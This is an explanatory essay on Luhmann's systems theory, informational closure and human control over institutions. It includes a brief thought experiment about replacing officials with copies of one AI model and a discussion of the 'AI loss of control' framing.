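Luhmann treats a mind as a self-producing system in which thoughts lead to further thoughts. A thought never occurs in somebody else's mind or in a conversation. A judge thinks a great deal during a hearing, but only what she says or writes becomes part of the case. Her body is a different system, which produces cells. If a social system consists of the elements it produces, then the judge is not part of the court, because the court did not produce her. Luhmann later summed this up as "Only communication can communicate," a sentence that has annoyed many readers.

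In the sixth chapter of *Social Systems*, Luhmann anticipates the objection that moving human beings into society's environment makes them less important. He replies that a system exists only by being different from its environment, so the environment is as necessary to it as its own elements are. He also thought that people gained freedom by the move, including the freedom to be unreasonable or immoral, because a part of society has to fit in with the rest. In a 1992 article for the *Cardozo Law Review*, he suggested that his theory might be titled "Taking Individuals Seriously".

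In 1984, Luhmann gave the name *interpenetration* to the way people and social systems make each other possible. Each lets the other use abilities it has already developed. A court depends on judges and lawyers who can follow an argument, remember a precedent and doubt a witness, and procedure cannot replace these abilities. A child, in turn, learns to think in a language that other people speak to her.

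In the third section of the same chapter, Luhmann makes clear how much independence he claims for social systems. He writes that they can form only if life and consciousness reproduce themselves. Social systems can therefore reproduce themselves only if life and consciousness are certain to continue. He remarks that this sounds trivial and will surprise no one, then adds that the dependence runs in both directions, because human life and consciousness also need an environment, and society is part of it.

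Luhmann claimed that society is autonomous in the sense that its operations are closed, meaning that only a communication can continue a communication. People still have to be there for this to happen, and Luhmann cannot have believed that society could go on without them. If every human being died tonight, the statute books and the money would remain, but communication would stop because no one would be left to understand anything. Whether a machine could do the understanding is a separate question.

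Luhmann's theory is consistent with the fact that any one person can be replaced. A court case involving a factory can continue after the judge retires and the factory's owner dies, because others take their places. Durkheim had already made the same point about soldiers and suicide rates. On Luhmann's account, social systems need a continuing supply of minds with suitable abilities. He does not say how different those minds could be before courts began to rule differently.

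Placing people in the environment of society is partly a choice about classification, as it was for Parsons, but it has the advantage of reminding us that a court uses only a small part of what a judge thinks, and that she cannot control how her words affect later cases. Weber could have accepted both points without placing people outside society.

### Maturana's objection

Maturana never accepted Luhmann's use of his idea. Becerra and Giordano report his view that communications give rise to further communications only thanks to living beings, so a social system does not produce its own components. He also objected on moral grounds, telling Pörksen in a later book of conversations that if individuals are merely the background of the social system, the theory gives them the status of slaves, who have to function and cannot complain about what happens to them.

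Luhmann replied that if individuals were the components, a social system would be no more than a collection of interacting organisms. He also attributed Maturana's resistance to strong feelings about leaving actual human beings outside the system. This explains why someone might hold the view but doesn't show that it is wrong. Luhmann had a better answer in his sixth chapter, where he agreed that there are no communications without living people.

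The remaining disagreement is about the word "produce". A ruling does not produce an appeal in the way that enzymes in a cell physically put molecules together. It is more like a move in chess, which determines what Black may do next, although Black still has to pick up a piece and move it. A record of the game need not mention the players, and each move in it makes sense only in relation to the moves before it. Luhmann's claim that communications produce communications is plausible if it means that earlier communications determine what can count as an answer. An appeal, for example, is an appeal only because there has been a ruling. But this relation is weaker than the one between an enzyme and the molecule it makes.

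Maturana set a strict standard for the stronger relation. When critics asked why his computer simulation of a self-producing system was not alive, he answered that the computer, like a puppeteer, had to drive the simulated elements, whereas real molecules move by themselves when given energy. Rulings and appeals do not move by themselves, so by this standard a legal system is not autopoietic either.

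The complaint about slavery is less convincing. Whether people can object to what happens to them depends on whether they can vote, go to court or strike, not on whether sociologists count them as parts of society. Maturana's alternative is also awkwardly narrow. He reserved the word "social" for relations in which people accept one another, which he called love, and denied it to relations based on obedience, competition or war. Much of what goes on in an army or a tax office would then not be social, and sociologists would need another word for it. He kept this definition in *What Is Sociology?* (2015), where he asked sociologists to study how people come to leave that social way of living.

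### Boundaries and components

In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, the British systems theorist John Mingers (1995) explains that people have been tempted to call organisations autopoietic because organisations keep their identity while their members and structures change, as a body does while it replaces its cells. The cybernetician Stafford Beer was certain that any cohesive social institution was autopoietic, because it survives, and he listed firms, schools, hospitals and whole countries as examples.

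Many mechanisms can produce this sort of persistence. A wooden ship can keep its name for a century while shipwrights replace every plank, but the planks do not make one another. Autopoiesis requires that the components produce the components and that some of them form a boundary. Mingers doubted that social systems meet either condition. If the components of a firm are its employees, the firm does not produce them, because they were born and educated elsewhere. If the components are communications, Maturana's objection applies again, because employees write the emails. A firm also has no membrane, since its staff go home in the evening and some of them work for two firms at once.

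In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published six rules for deciding whether something is autopoietic. An investigator has to identify a boundary and components, and check that the components interact because of their own properties. The boundary must hold together because neighbouring components attract or repel one another. Finally, interactions within the system must produce the components of the boundary and all the others. In *Social Autopoiesis?* Hugo Urrestarazu applies these rules to social systems. He warns that self-organisation and autonomous-looking behaviour are not enough to satisfy them, and that one has to examine where the components are and when they interact.

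The farmer's lawsuit does poorly on this test. Rulings have dates, but their location hardly matters, and they don't sit side by side to form a barrier that keeps other things out. This would not have troubled Luhmann, who had deliberately dropped the requirement of a boundary in space. He considered society the most clearly closed system because no communication takes place outside it, which is true only because he defined society as the whole of communication.

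Luhmann's kind of boundary is harder to find for smaller systems. Suppose the factory's owner calls the farmer and offers her $30,000 to drop the case. His call is part of a business negotiation and a legal dispute, and if the two have been neighbours for thirty years, it may also be part of a friendship. Luhmann could answer that the call belongs to whichever systems later take it up, such as the law if a lawyer mentions it in court. This rule is workable, but it lets an observer draw the boundary only afterwards, whereas a cell cannot exist without a membrane already in place.

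In 1981, Varela proposed calling units such as conversations autonomous rather than autopoietic, because they are closed by instructions and agreement in language, not by production. Sociologists still disagree about whether to follow him. Hugo Cadenas and Marcelo Arnold, in *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms* (2015), defend the extension of autopoiesis to society. A commentary on their article, *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, objects that it is unclear which concept of autopoiesis they mean, or why social theory needs one.

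The objection seems right. Everything Luhmann wanted to show with the lawsuit follows from operational closure, which requires only that legal communications connect with other legal communications. Calling this self-production also suggests that the communications produce one another without help, as molecules do, and Luhmann's sixth chapter contradicts that.

### Whether the theory explains anything

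In *Foundations Of Niklas Luhmann's Theory Of Social Systems* (1999), the philosopher and economist Alex Viskovatoff admires Luhmann's treatment of meaning but thinks Luhmann made a poor choice in drawing on Maturana's biology. Viskovatoff argues that the theory of autopoiesis describes living things without explaining them, and that it even implies viruses are impossible. Viruses do look like an awkward case for the theory, because a virus causes a cell to build something other than the cell itself.

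Viskovatoff applies the criticism to society in the section *System Theory and Empirical Science*. He argues that an adequate theory should explain how communications come about, but Luhmann says only that social systems produce communications because that is what social systems do. This is circular, like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Luhmann admitted most of this. He said that autopoiesis by itself explains nothing, in biology or in sociology, and that researchers have to add more specific theories. The concept describes one operation following another but doesn't explain why a particular operation comes next. Defenders can fairly say that Viskovatoff expects too much of a definition, but they then have to provide the explanation from some other part of the theory.

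In the fourth chapter of *Social Systems*, Luhmann argues that communication is unlikely to succeed, since the person addressed may not understand, may be out of reach, or may refuse. Certain media, such as money, power and truth, make acceptance more likely. For example, a driller who would not dig a well for a stranger out of kindness will do it for $8,000. This explains why strangers cooperate so much in a modern economy. But the explanation depends on what the driller wants and on his expectation that other people will accept the money from him, which is the kind of explanation Weber had asked for.

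Luhmann could accept that minds influence the economy, since he placed them in its environment and never claimed that a system's environment has no influence on it. But then one cannot explain how the system develops by looking at the system alone. Explaining why the factory's owner paid the $50,000 instead of moving his money abroad requires knowing something about him, or about people like him.

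Luhmann's use of functions has a similar limit. He asked what problem an arrangement solves and what else might have solved it. Courts settle disputes, for example, but so do elders and duels. This avoids Elster's objection to theories in which a system gets whatever would benefit it, because Luhmann did not claim that a problem brings about its own solution. For the same reason, his analysis does not explain why the farmer's country has courts rather than duels.

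### Whether closure comes in degrees

The Dutch information scientist Loet Leydesdorff spent much of his career measuring communication among scientists through the words their papers share and the works they cite. He objects that Luhmann's concept of operational closure hinders this work, because if closure is part of the definition of a social system, no measurement could show that a system is only partly closed.

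Luhmann held that a system is either autopoietic (self-producing) or not, and repeated Maturana's comparison that a woman cannot be a little pregnant. Some legal scholars who worked with his theory found this hard to maintain. Marcelo Neves argued that outside pressures influenced Brazilian law too much for it to be self-producing. Gunther Teubner thought that a legal system could become autonomous by degrees.

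A defender of Luhmann can distinguish operations from structures. When a judge takes a bribe, the structures that should guide her have failed, but her ruling is still a ruling. The loser can appeal against it and other courts can cite it, so one legal operation still follows another. This distinction rescues operational closure, but it also shows how little a litigant can learn from the concept, because a court that decides according to bribes is as operationally closed as one that follows the statute.

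In *Can inter-human communications be modeled as "autopoietic"?* (2014), Leydesdorff agrees that autopoiesis can model how expectations develop when people communicate. But he thinks that minds and communications do more than depend on each other, because people reflect on what others are communicating and change what they say as a result. Some people are much better at this than others, so the model has to allow for differences between people, and researchers have to measure how much those differences matter.

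For the farmer's court, a researcher could collect several thousand rulings and test how well the claims, statutes and precedents predict the outcomes. She could then add information about who each judge was and what they were like. If the predictions did not improve, the details about the judges would add nothing to what the legal record already contained, a property called informational closure. If the predictions did improve, the course of the law would depend on its judges. That would not count against Luhmann's theory, because every ruling would still have answered a claim.

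## Testing whether a society's course depends on who its members are

Some philosophers argue that social facts never cause anything, because only individuals do. They would therefore say that it cannot matter much whether facts about the judges improve the predictions for the farmer's court.

### The exclusion argument

Suppose that unemployment rises in a town and crime rises soon afterwards. Supervenience implies that something must have changed among individuals, and in this case 800 people lost their jobs. Their losses, frustration and opportunities are enough to explain the thefts they commit, so the unemployment rate itself seems to have no further effect. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this *exclusion argument* for the relation between mind and brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument makes any supervenient property *epiphenomenal*, meaning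 that the property accompanies events without affecting them.

The usual reply starts from *multiple realisation*, the fact that different arrangements of individuals can make up the same social fact. Hilary Putnam in 1967 and Jerry Fodor in 1974 had applied the idea to mental states, and philosophers of social science took it up in the 1980s. Harold Kincaid pointed out that many different beliefs and relations could amount to a revolution or a bureaucracy. Similarly, any 800 people without work would give the town the same unemployment rate.

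Multiple realisation shows only that the unemployment rate is not the same thing as one particular set of jobless people. To claim that the rate causes crime, one also needs the view of causation that List and Spiekermann (2013) applied to the Copenhagen summit in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. On that view, the rate is the cause if it made the difference to crime and exactly who was jobless did not.

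Kim's defenders can reject this account of causes and insist that thieves, not rates, commit thefts. But by the same reasoning, thieves would have no causal powers either, since a decision to steal supervenes on the state of someone's brain cells. Some holists argue similarly about explanation that anyone who prefers individuals to institutions because individuals are the smaller parts should also prefer cells to individuals, and molecules to cells.

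Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, disputes the assumption that the lowest level is complete by itself. Ellis argues that the algorithm determines the outcome in a computer, so an account of the electrons that omits the algorithm leaves out something that affects them. Defenders of Kim can reply that the algorithm is physically present in the chip, so a full description of the chip would include it.

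A sociologist can leave this dispute open. Even if individuals cause everything that happens in a society, whether *different* individuals would have caused something different is an empirical question.

### Comparing two predictions

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give the question an exact form. They start with a *micro process* *X*, the full state of all the parts at each moment. For a town, *X* might include every inhabitant's job, income and opinions. A *macro process* *Z* is anything one can compute from *X*, such as the unemployment rate. *Z* is *informationally closed* if

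*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*)

for futures of every length. The symbol *I* stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Yesterday's toss gives 0 bits of information about today's.

The left side measures how well the unemployment rate's own history predicts its future, and the right side measures how well the complete life histories of all the inhabitants predict it. The right side can never be smaller, since anyone with the life histories can work out the rate's history. Closure means the two sides are equal, so knowing the life histories doesn't improve the prediction.

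Neither prediction has to be accurate for a system to pass the test. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is informationally closed because nothing in the past predicts it. A quantity that never changes is also closed, because its own past predicts it perfectly. So a law that no possible official would repeal passes the test trivially. This formula does not test for Luhmann's operational closure, which is a different property.

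### Two officials

The following example uses invented numbers. A rule is in force, and at the start of each period a lottery appoints one of two officials, Adler or Brandt, with equal chances. At the end of the period, that official keeps or repeals the rule. After a repeal, there is no rule for one period, and then parliament passes a new one.

| | Adler's chance of repealing | Brandt's chance of repealing | Repeal rate in the record | Gain from knowing the official |
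|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alike | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 bits |
| Officials different | 5% | 15% | 10% | 0.021 bits |

No one could tell from the record of rules and repeals alone whether the officials were alike. The lottery starts afresh each period, so even a rule's survival for thirty periods is no evidence of who is in office now.

The gain in the last column is the average reduction in uncertainty from knowing which official is in office. An event with a 10 per cent chance carries 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If the officials differ, the uncertainty is 0.286 bits with Adler in office and 0.610 bits with Brandt, under whom a repeal is more likely. The average is 0.448 bits, so knowing the official removes 0.021 bits for each period in which a rule is in force, less than a twentieth of the total. Even a researcher who knew who was in office would need about 140 decisions from each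 official to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

Yet parliament could use this difference to greatly change how long a rule lasts. Under the lottery, a rule lasts 10 periods on average. If parliament always appoints Adler, the average is 20, and if it always appoints Brandt, the average is less than seven. The choice of appointee can therefore have a large effect even when the gap in prediction is small. The gap is small because a repeal is rare in any single period, whoever is in office, so most predictions of "no repeal" come true anyway. But the effect of the appointment builds up over many periods.

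The gap can also be large when the record seems to have no pattern. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state example that one can picture as an office with a locked drawer. Each period, an official tosses a coin to settle the next period's decision and locks the result in the drawer. Past published decisions don't help predict the next one, but anyone who opens the drawer can predict it with certainty, so the gap is one bit.

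### When individual differences drop out

Prediction is not the same as causation, so Rosas and colleagues also define *causal closure*. They group detailed histories of *X* together if they lead to the same forecast for *Z*, then group the histories of *Z* alone by the same rule. *Z* is causally closed if both methods give the same groups.

When Adler and Brandt differ, the detailed histories fall into three groups: a rule in force with Adler in office, a rule in force with Brandt in office, and no rule. The public record gives only two groups because it does not distinguish the officials. When Adler and Brandt are alike, the detailed histories also fall into two groups, because who is in office no longer affects the forecast.

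Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure each imply the other. If some detail about individuals changes the forecast, it adds information that the public record lacks, so there is a gap. If no detail changes the forecast, there is no gap and the groups match.

There is also a more practical criterion for *Markov processes*, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. Suppose one merges several states into a single lump. The process is *strongly lumpable* if all the states in a lump have the same chance of moving to each of the other lumps. The paper's smallest example has three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, of which it merges *a* and *b*. The merged process is closed if

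*p*(*c* | *a*) = *p*(*c* | *b*),

that is, if *c* is equally likely to follow *a* and *b*. For the two officials, let *a* be a rule in force under Adler, *b* a rule in force under Brandt, and *c* a repeal. The condition then requires that Adler and Brandt be equally likely to repeal the rule.

If the officials differ in how likely they are to repeal, the process is only *weakly lumpable*. The public record looks like a simple Markov process with a 10 per cent chance of repeal, but only because the lottery keeps mixing the officials in equal shares. If Adler were certain to hold office in the first period, the chance of repeal in that period would be 5 per cent. A steady record may therefore reflect a steady mixture of people, which is another reason Durkheim's suicide rates could not establish closure.

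Rosas and colleagues compare a closed process to software. When a computer runs the command *c* = *a* + *b*, *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b*, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors make no difference. Many different machines could run the same command. A society with a closed course would run on its members roughly as software runs on a machine.

### Closed systems still need their parts and can be steered

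A closed institution needs members to keep running, just as a program needs power. If Adler and Brandt are alike, it does not matter which of them is in office, but if both stay at home, nobody can repeal anything. Rosas and colleagues add that a closed process may not run on every kind of material, because the causal relations among the parts determine which macro processes are possible.

Closure does not prevent control either. One of their examples is a standard model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chance of picking one from the left is three in four, whichever 30 they are. Someone who wants more gas on the right can move ten molecules across, and it makes no difference which ten. But the numbers tend towards 20 on each side, so a lasting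 change would require something like a one-way valve.

When Adler and Brandt each have a 10 per cent chance of repealing the rule in any period, parliament cannot lower that chance by choosing between them, but it can similarly require both to agree before a repeal takes effect. If they decide independently, the chance of repeal in any period falls to 1 per cent and the rule's expected life rises from 10 periods to 100. That is five times the expected life parliament could achieve in the other version of the example by always appointing the more cautious official.

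So a closed system may be easy to steer through system-level measures, such as procedures, taxes or quotas, even though replacing personnel has no effect. But closure does not guarantee that anyone has the power to use such measures. For example, parliament can require a second signature only if it has authority over the office.

### Replacing the officials with copies of one AI model

Suppose Adler and Brandt differ in how likely they are to repeal the rule, and parliament replaces them with two copies of one AI model that has a 10 per cent chance of repealing it each period. The public record looks the same as before, but knowing which copy is on duty no longer improves the prediction, so the gap falls from 0.021 bits to zero. Parliament also can no longer influence how long the rule lasts by choosing whom to appoint. Even if it always appoints the first copy, the rule's expected life stays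 at 10 periods.

A second signature may also protect a rule less when both signers are copies of one model. Adler and Brandt, deciding independently, would both favour repeal in 0.75 per cent of periods, which gives the rule an expected life of 133 periods. Two copies that receive the same file may reach the same decision for the same reasons. If they always agree, the second signature changes nothing and the rule's expected life remains 10 periods. The result for real copies would probably fall between these two figures, depending on how much their answers vary by chance and whether they see the same information.

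Whoever can change the model gains a power that nobody had before, because one change takes effect at once in every office that uses it. Lowering the model's chance of repealing the rule to 5 per cent doubles the rule's expected life in all of them. To do the same with human officials, parliament would have to find someone like Adler for each office. An institution whose decision-makers are more alike can thus be harder to influence through appointments but easier to influence through one central decision.

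The copies also show a limitation of the formula, which measures only the effect of differences that occurred. The gap can be zero because something forces different people to behave alike, as when competition drives a devout shopkeeper out of business, or because the people, or the copies, are already alike. A newcomer with different habits would change little where competition is strict, but another AI model might repeal the rule half the time. Years of data from a single model would not reveal this. The same problem arose with the Copenhagen summit.

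### Why unequal influence breaks closure

In a large population, closure depends on how people influence one another as well as on how alike they are. *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* (Banisch, Lima and Araújo, 2011) studies a simple model in which everyone holds one of two opinions. At each step, two people are chosen at random, and the first adopts the opinion of the second. If 30 people out of 100 favour a proposal, the chance that the number rises to 31 is 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 per cent, and the chance that it falls to 29 is the same. The group eventually becomes unanimous, with a 30 per cent chance that it favours the proposal, regardless of which 30 people favoured it at the start.

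The head count is closed in this way because every pair of people is equally likely to meet. Suppose one of the 100 is a broadcaster, and people listen to her half the time and to someone picked at random the other half. If she is among the 30 in favour, the chance of reaching 31 at the next step is 45.5 per cent. If she is among the 70 against, it is 10.5 per cent. The head count is 30 in both cases, so it no longer predicts the next step as well as a list of who is in favour would. Friendships had a similar effect in Granovetter's crowds.

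Banisch and colleagues show that counting opinions separately within each group can restore closure, provided that the members of a group all have the same pattern of contacts. For the broadcaster's town, this means recording her opinion and how many of the other 99 people hold each opinion, which still requires only 200 states. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) notes that a full description of *N* people with two possible opinions has 2^*N* states, which is about 10^30 for 100 people.

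But it is debatable whether the broadcaster's opinion is a society-level fact. Holists commonly count social roles, such as being a nurse or a bus driver, as social phenomena, while many individualists treat them as properties of individuals. If researchers can add any detail to the macro description, they can always achieve closure, if necessary by listing every person in the society. The claim that a society's course is closed therefore means little until someone specifies which facts count as social, and it is stronger when fewer facts count.

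Closure with a short list of social facts is probably uncommon. Rosas and colleagues note that most ways of summarising a Markov process destroy its Markov property. They do describe a promising case, a model of refugees moving between towns and camps. Under certain conditions, the number of people at each place predicts the later numbers as well as a list of where each person is. An aid agency could then forecast how full its camps will be without simulating every refugee. The forecast would get worse if families with small children stayed longer than single men and the agency recorded only the number of people at each place.

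Group agency does not guarantee closure either, since a court's next ruling may still depend on who its judges are.

### Applying the test to real institutions

Reading the formula causally depends on observing all the relevant conditions. Suppose that quiet periods and crises are equally common and occur at random, and that any official repeals the rule with a chance of 5 per cent in a quiet period and 15 per cent in a crisis. Suppose also that Adler serves only in quiet periods and Brandt only in crises. If the data don't record which periods are crises, knowing the official still adds 0.021 bits, but always appointing Adler would now leave the rule's expected life at 10 periods. The lottery in the original example prevented this mistake by making appointments independent of circumstances. Researchers have the same advantage when courts assign cases to judges by lot.

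When data are incomplete, Rosas and colleagues advise treating causal closure only as a best guess from the available knowledge. They also assume that the process is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time, although they think this assumption can be relaxed. The assumption is hard for a society to meet. For example, a test on a century of rulings would mix judges who worked under different laws, with different training and different kinds of cases.

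Limited data is another obstacle. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 decisions, ten from each of 100 officials, and every official has exactly a 10 per cent chance of repealing any rule. By luck, some will have repealed none of their ten rules and others three. A naive calculation would then show that knowing the official adds about 0.08 bits, four times the real gap between Adler and Brandt. The researcher can avoid this error by testing her predictions on decisions she did not use to make them, but she could easily miss a true gap of 0.021 bits. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that applying their theory to large systems is not straightforward, and all the cases they work through are models.

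The closest study of real social data is probably *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (DeDeo, 2015), although it does not calculate informational closure. DeDeo examined the histories of 62 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages and classified each edit by whether it was a *revert*, which restores an earlier version and so undoes someone else's work. For each page, he fitted a model with hidden states that differ in how likely the next edit is to be a revert. The pages alternated between a calmer mode and one with about 2.5 times as many reverts, and they stayed in one mode for 190 days on average. The page on George W. Bush switched only sixteen times in 45,448 edits.

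DeDeo then checked whether the switches coincided with the activity of difficult editors, whom he defined as those blocked by administrators more often per edit than 95 per cent of the people editing the same page. Such an editor was the most active one around 212 of the 710 switches to high conflict, and chance alone would have produced 208. The switches did not coincide with unusual turnover among editors either. About 20 per cent of the editors active just before a switch were still active just after it, compared with 18 per cent at an arbitrary point in a page's history.

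These results suggest that a page's course does not depend much on whether a known troublemaker turns up. They are much weaker evidence that it does not depend on who the editors are. DeDeo tested only one trait, and editors who have never been blocked can start quarrels too. The figure of 208 would vary by about 12 in either direction by chance, so the test could have missed a modest effect. A full test would also need the identities and past behaviour of each page's editors.

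Administrators could not easily steer the pages, however. They can *protect* a page by restricting who may edit it, and they can lift the restriction later. Only 136 of 1,545 such decisions came within ten edits of a switch, though this is more than the 35 expected by chance. When a new restriction coincided with a switch, the page moved to the calmer mode 80 per cent of the time. Protection therefore seems to have the intended effect, but seldom. The comparison may be unfair to the administrators, who tend to step in when a conflict is already severe and may only want to stop vandalism for a few days.

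DeDeo concludes that the switches may come from decentralised processes. He suggests that the constant turnover of editors could keep pages poised between calm and conflict. If so, a page's course would depend on editors coming and going, even if it mattered little which editors they were.

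## How people control institutions and how that control is lost

Wikipedia's administrators could calm a page by protecting it, but they seldom did so just as it switched to conflict. People can therefore have the means to change something without controlling it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An outcome does not count as controlled if it would have happened anyway, like the sunrise, or if it came about by luck, like a lottery win.

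In institutions, *human control over collective outcomes* means that people, acting together, can set and change the goals that institutions serve and get those goals carried out. They can do this without directing every step. For example, a delivery company may set routes and pay bonuses for punctuality but let its drivers decide how to drive. The company is in control if the parcels arrive on time.

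Control in this sense always belongs to someone and concerns a particular goal. A finance minister may firmly control a tax office that voters do not control at all. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it, as when a flood destroys the tax records and the minister can no longer collect what is due.

### Setting goals, observing, correcting and replacing

Suppose a city council wants every child who needs a dentist to see one within a month. The council must be able to agree on this goal, and to drop it later if something else matters more. It must also observe the results. If the clinics report only an average wait of three weeks, the council will not learn about the forty children who have waited a year. Once it learns of them, it must be able to correct the problem soon enough to help, for instance by paying for more dentists.

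The managers of the clinics also have their own aims, which the council cannot change at will. It can offer bonuses or threaten penalties, but if these fail it needs to be able to replace the managers. Chin and colleagues consider the power to remove leaders, between elections if necessary, part of a democracy's ability to correct its mistakes. But replacing a manager helps only if the next one behaves differently, and the council may never see a reason to replace anyone if the managers themselves supply the figures on waiting times.

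Humanity as a whole lacks most of this machinery. Chin and colleagues write that it has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of observing and correcting what happens. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and their institutions do. But they also describe how humanity controlled one outcome. After scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. Humanity can therefore exert control without a single seat of authority, but governments have to build the means afresh for each problem, and a few large countries can prevent them from doing so.

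Some followers of Luhmann deny that anyone can control a social system. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a self-producing system and never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement" instead, which means studying how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that the delivery company does much the same with its bonuses, and they call it control. The choice of word matters because "disturbance" alone does not distinguish interventions that achieve their purpose, such as fines that reduce pollution, from those that do not.

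### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on control that he called the law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs as much variety as the disturbances it has to counteract, where *variety* means the number of different states something can be in or different responses someone can make.

Imagine a benefits agency that serves six kinds of household, which need $100, $200, $300, $400, $500 and $600 a week. If the agency has only one rate of payment, the six kinds of household end up with six different errors. If it has two rates, $200 and $500, the best it can do is this:

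| Household's need | $100 | $200 | $300 | $400 | $500 | $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $200 | $200 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Error | +$100 | 0 | −$100 | +$100 | 0 | −$100 |

Three different results remain. With three rates the agency can reduce them to two, but it can give every household what it needs only if it has six. In general, if each response produces a different result in each kind of case, *D* kinds of case and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different results.

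The agency needs separate rates only for differences that matter to its goal. If an error of $100 is acceptable, two rates are enough. The agency must also be able to tell the households apart. If its application form distinguishes only the three smaller needs from the three larger ones, six rates are no better than two.

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who oversees such an agency. If the agency can go wrong in 100 ways that matter and the minister has five possible responses, at least 20 different results will remain. She can increase her own variety by appointing auditors and an ombudsman and by letting tribunals hear cases one at a time. Or she can reduce the agency's variety by imposing a uniform rule, which makes it easier to supervise. But the households remain as varied as before, so the rule may leave them to bear the errors.

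Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, since rules that keep subordinates obedient also limit what they can do. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A tribunal may have the power to cancel any debt, but it cancels few if hardly anyone appeals. Control also depends on speed. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater, and an election every three or four years is a slow way to correct an agency that sends thousands of letters a week.

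### Weber on bureaucracy

In *Economy and Society*, Weber argued that trained, salaried officials who follow written rules and keep files work faster and more predictably than the local notables who once governed part-time. He thought that a fully established bureaucracy was hard to oversee and among the hardest social structures to destroy. In his account, a single official can neither start nor stop its work, and the politician in charge has less expertise than the officials, who protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

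Weber also thought that a bureaucracy would work for anyone who gained control of it. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the others will carry on as before. Weber's bureaucracy therefore persists almost regardless of who its junior clerks are, but it does not run itself, because it still responds to orders from above. Whether the public controls it depends on who gives those orders and how much the public's representatives can find out. For this reason Weber argued in 1918 that the German parliament needed the right to investigate the administration and question its experts under oath.

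### Habermas's lifeworld and system

Jürgen Habermas worried that people could lose the ability to decide together what their institutions are for. His main work on this, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), distinguishes two ways of coordinating what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* explains both in detail.

Suppose several neighbours share a garden and have to decide who will water it in August. One says it is Anna's turn because she was away last summer. Anna can dispute whether that is true, whether the arrangement is fair, or whether the speaker means what he says. If she agrees, it is because she accepts the reasons. Habermas called this way of coordinating *communicative action*. The *lifeworld* is the background of shared knowledge and norms that lets the neighbours understand one another. Habermas also used the term for the parts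 of life, such as families and civil society, in which people mostly coordinate in this way.

The neighbours could instead pay a gardener, who does not have to be convinced that the arrangement is fair. Habermas called the parts of society that money and power coordinate the *system*, and his main examples were the economy and the state bureaucracy. Money and power replace discussion with rewards and penalties. This saves people a great deal of effort, since Hayek's tin users could never have reached an agreement by discussion, but it also means that people serve purposes they may not have in mind. An employee may work hard out of loyalty to her colleagues, while her work produces a profit for shareholders she has never met.

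Habermas argued that as societies modernised, the economy and the administration separated from the norms of everyday life. He called this the *uncoupling* of system and lifeworld and did not think it harmful in itself. But the system still needs what he called an anchor in the lifeworld. For example, money and power will not work unless people regard property law and the authority of officials as broadly legitimate.

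The harm comes from *colonization*, in which money and power replace discussion in areas where only discussion works. Parents cannot, for example, pay a child to believe that lying is wrong. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the closing chapter of the 1981 work, Habermas argues that money and power cannot replace discussion without harm in passing on culture, maintaining the bonds between members of a society, and raising children. He insisted that researchers must find out case by case when the economy and the administration have crossed this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a privatised hospital that turns away patients who cannot pay, without moral qualms, because its managers regard the matter as an economic transaction.

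If Habermas was right, people can lose control even when every institution does what its designers intended. They lose the first part of control, the ability to set goals, because they no longer discuss what the institutions should do. Carrigan's *Habermas on colonisation of the lifeworld* quotes at length a passage in which Habermas added that the people affected cannot combine their scattered views into a picture of the whole. They would then have trouble observing results as well.

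But Habermas did not say how to measure colonization, and it is unclear what should count as damage. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach objected that explaining what discussion does for a society does not show that anyone ought to protect discussion. A critic of the hospital needs a moral reason for treating sick people who cannot pay, and the distinction between system and lifeworld does not provide one.

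### The debate with Luhmann

Habermas and Luhmann began their public dispute in a book they published together in 1971. Kjaer writes in *Systems in Context* that the central question was whether people could still hope to free themselves through rational political steering. Habermas thought they could, and Luhmann did not.

In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas objects that Luhmann looks at society only from outside and sees only growing complexity. A systems theorist can describe the hospital's new policy as a disturbance in the relations between medicine and the economy, but to the patients it is a wrong, or even a threat to the kind of life they thought they shared with others. Habermas argues that an observer who leaves out the participants' view cannot tell social damage from mere adjustment.

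Luhmann and Habermas also disagreed about why people should accept the law. Luhmann argued in a 1969 book that procedures make decisions acceptable by absorbing disappointment. In Habermas's account (quoted in Harste, 2020, *Law and Morality*), the losing side in a lawsuit ends up isolated, with a grievance that now looks merely personal. The procedure produces an appearance of general acceptance without real agreement. Habermas replied that legal procedures make a decision legitimate only if they leave room for moral argument, so that people can challenge the justification of the rule itself.

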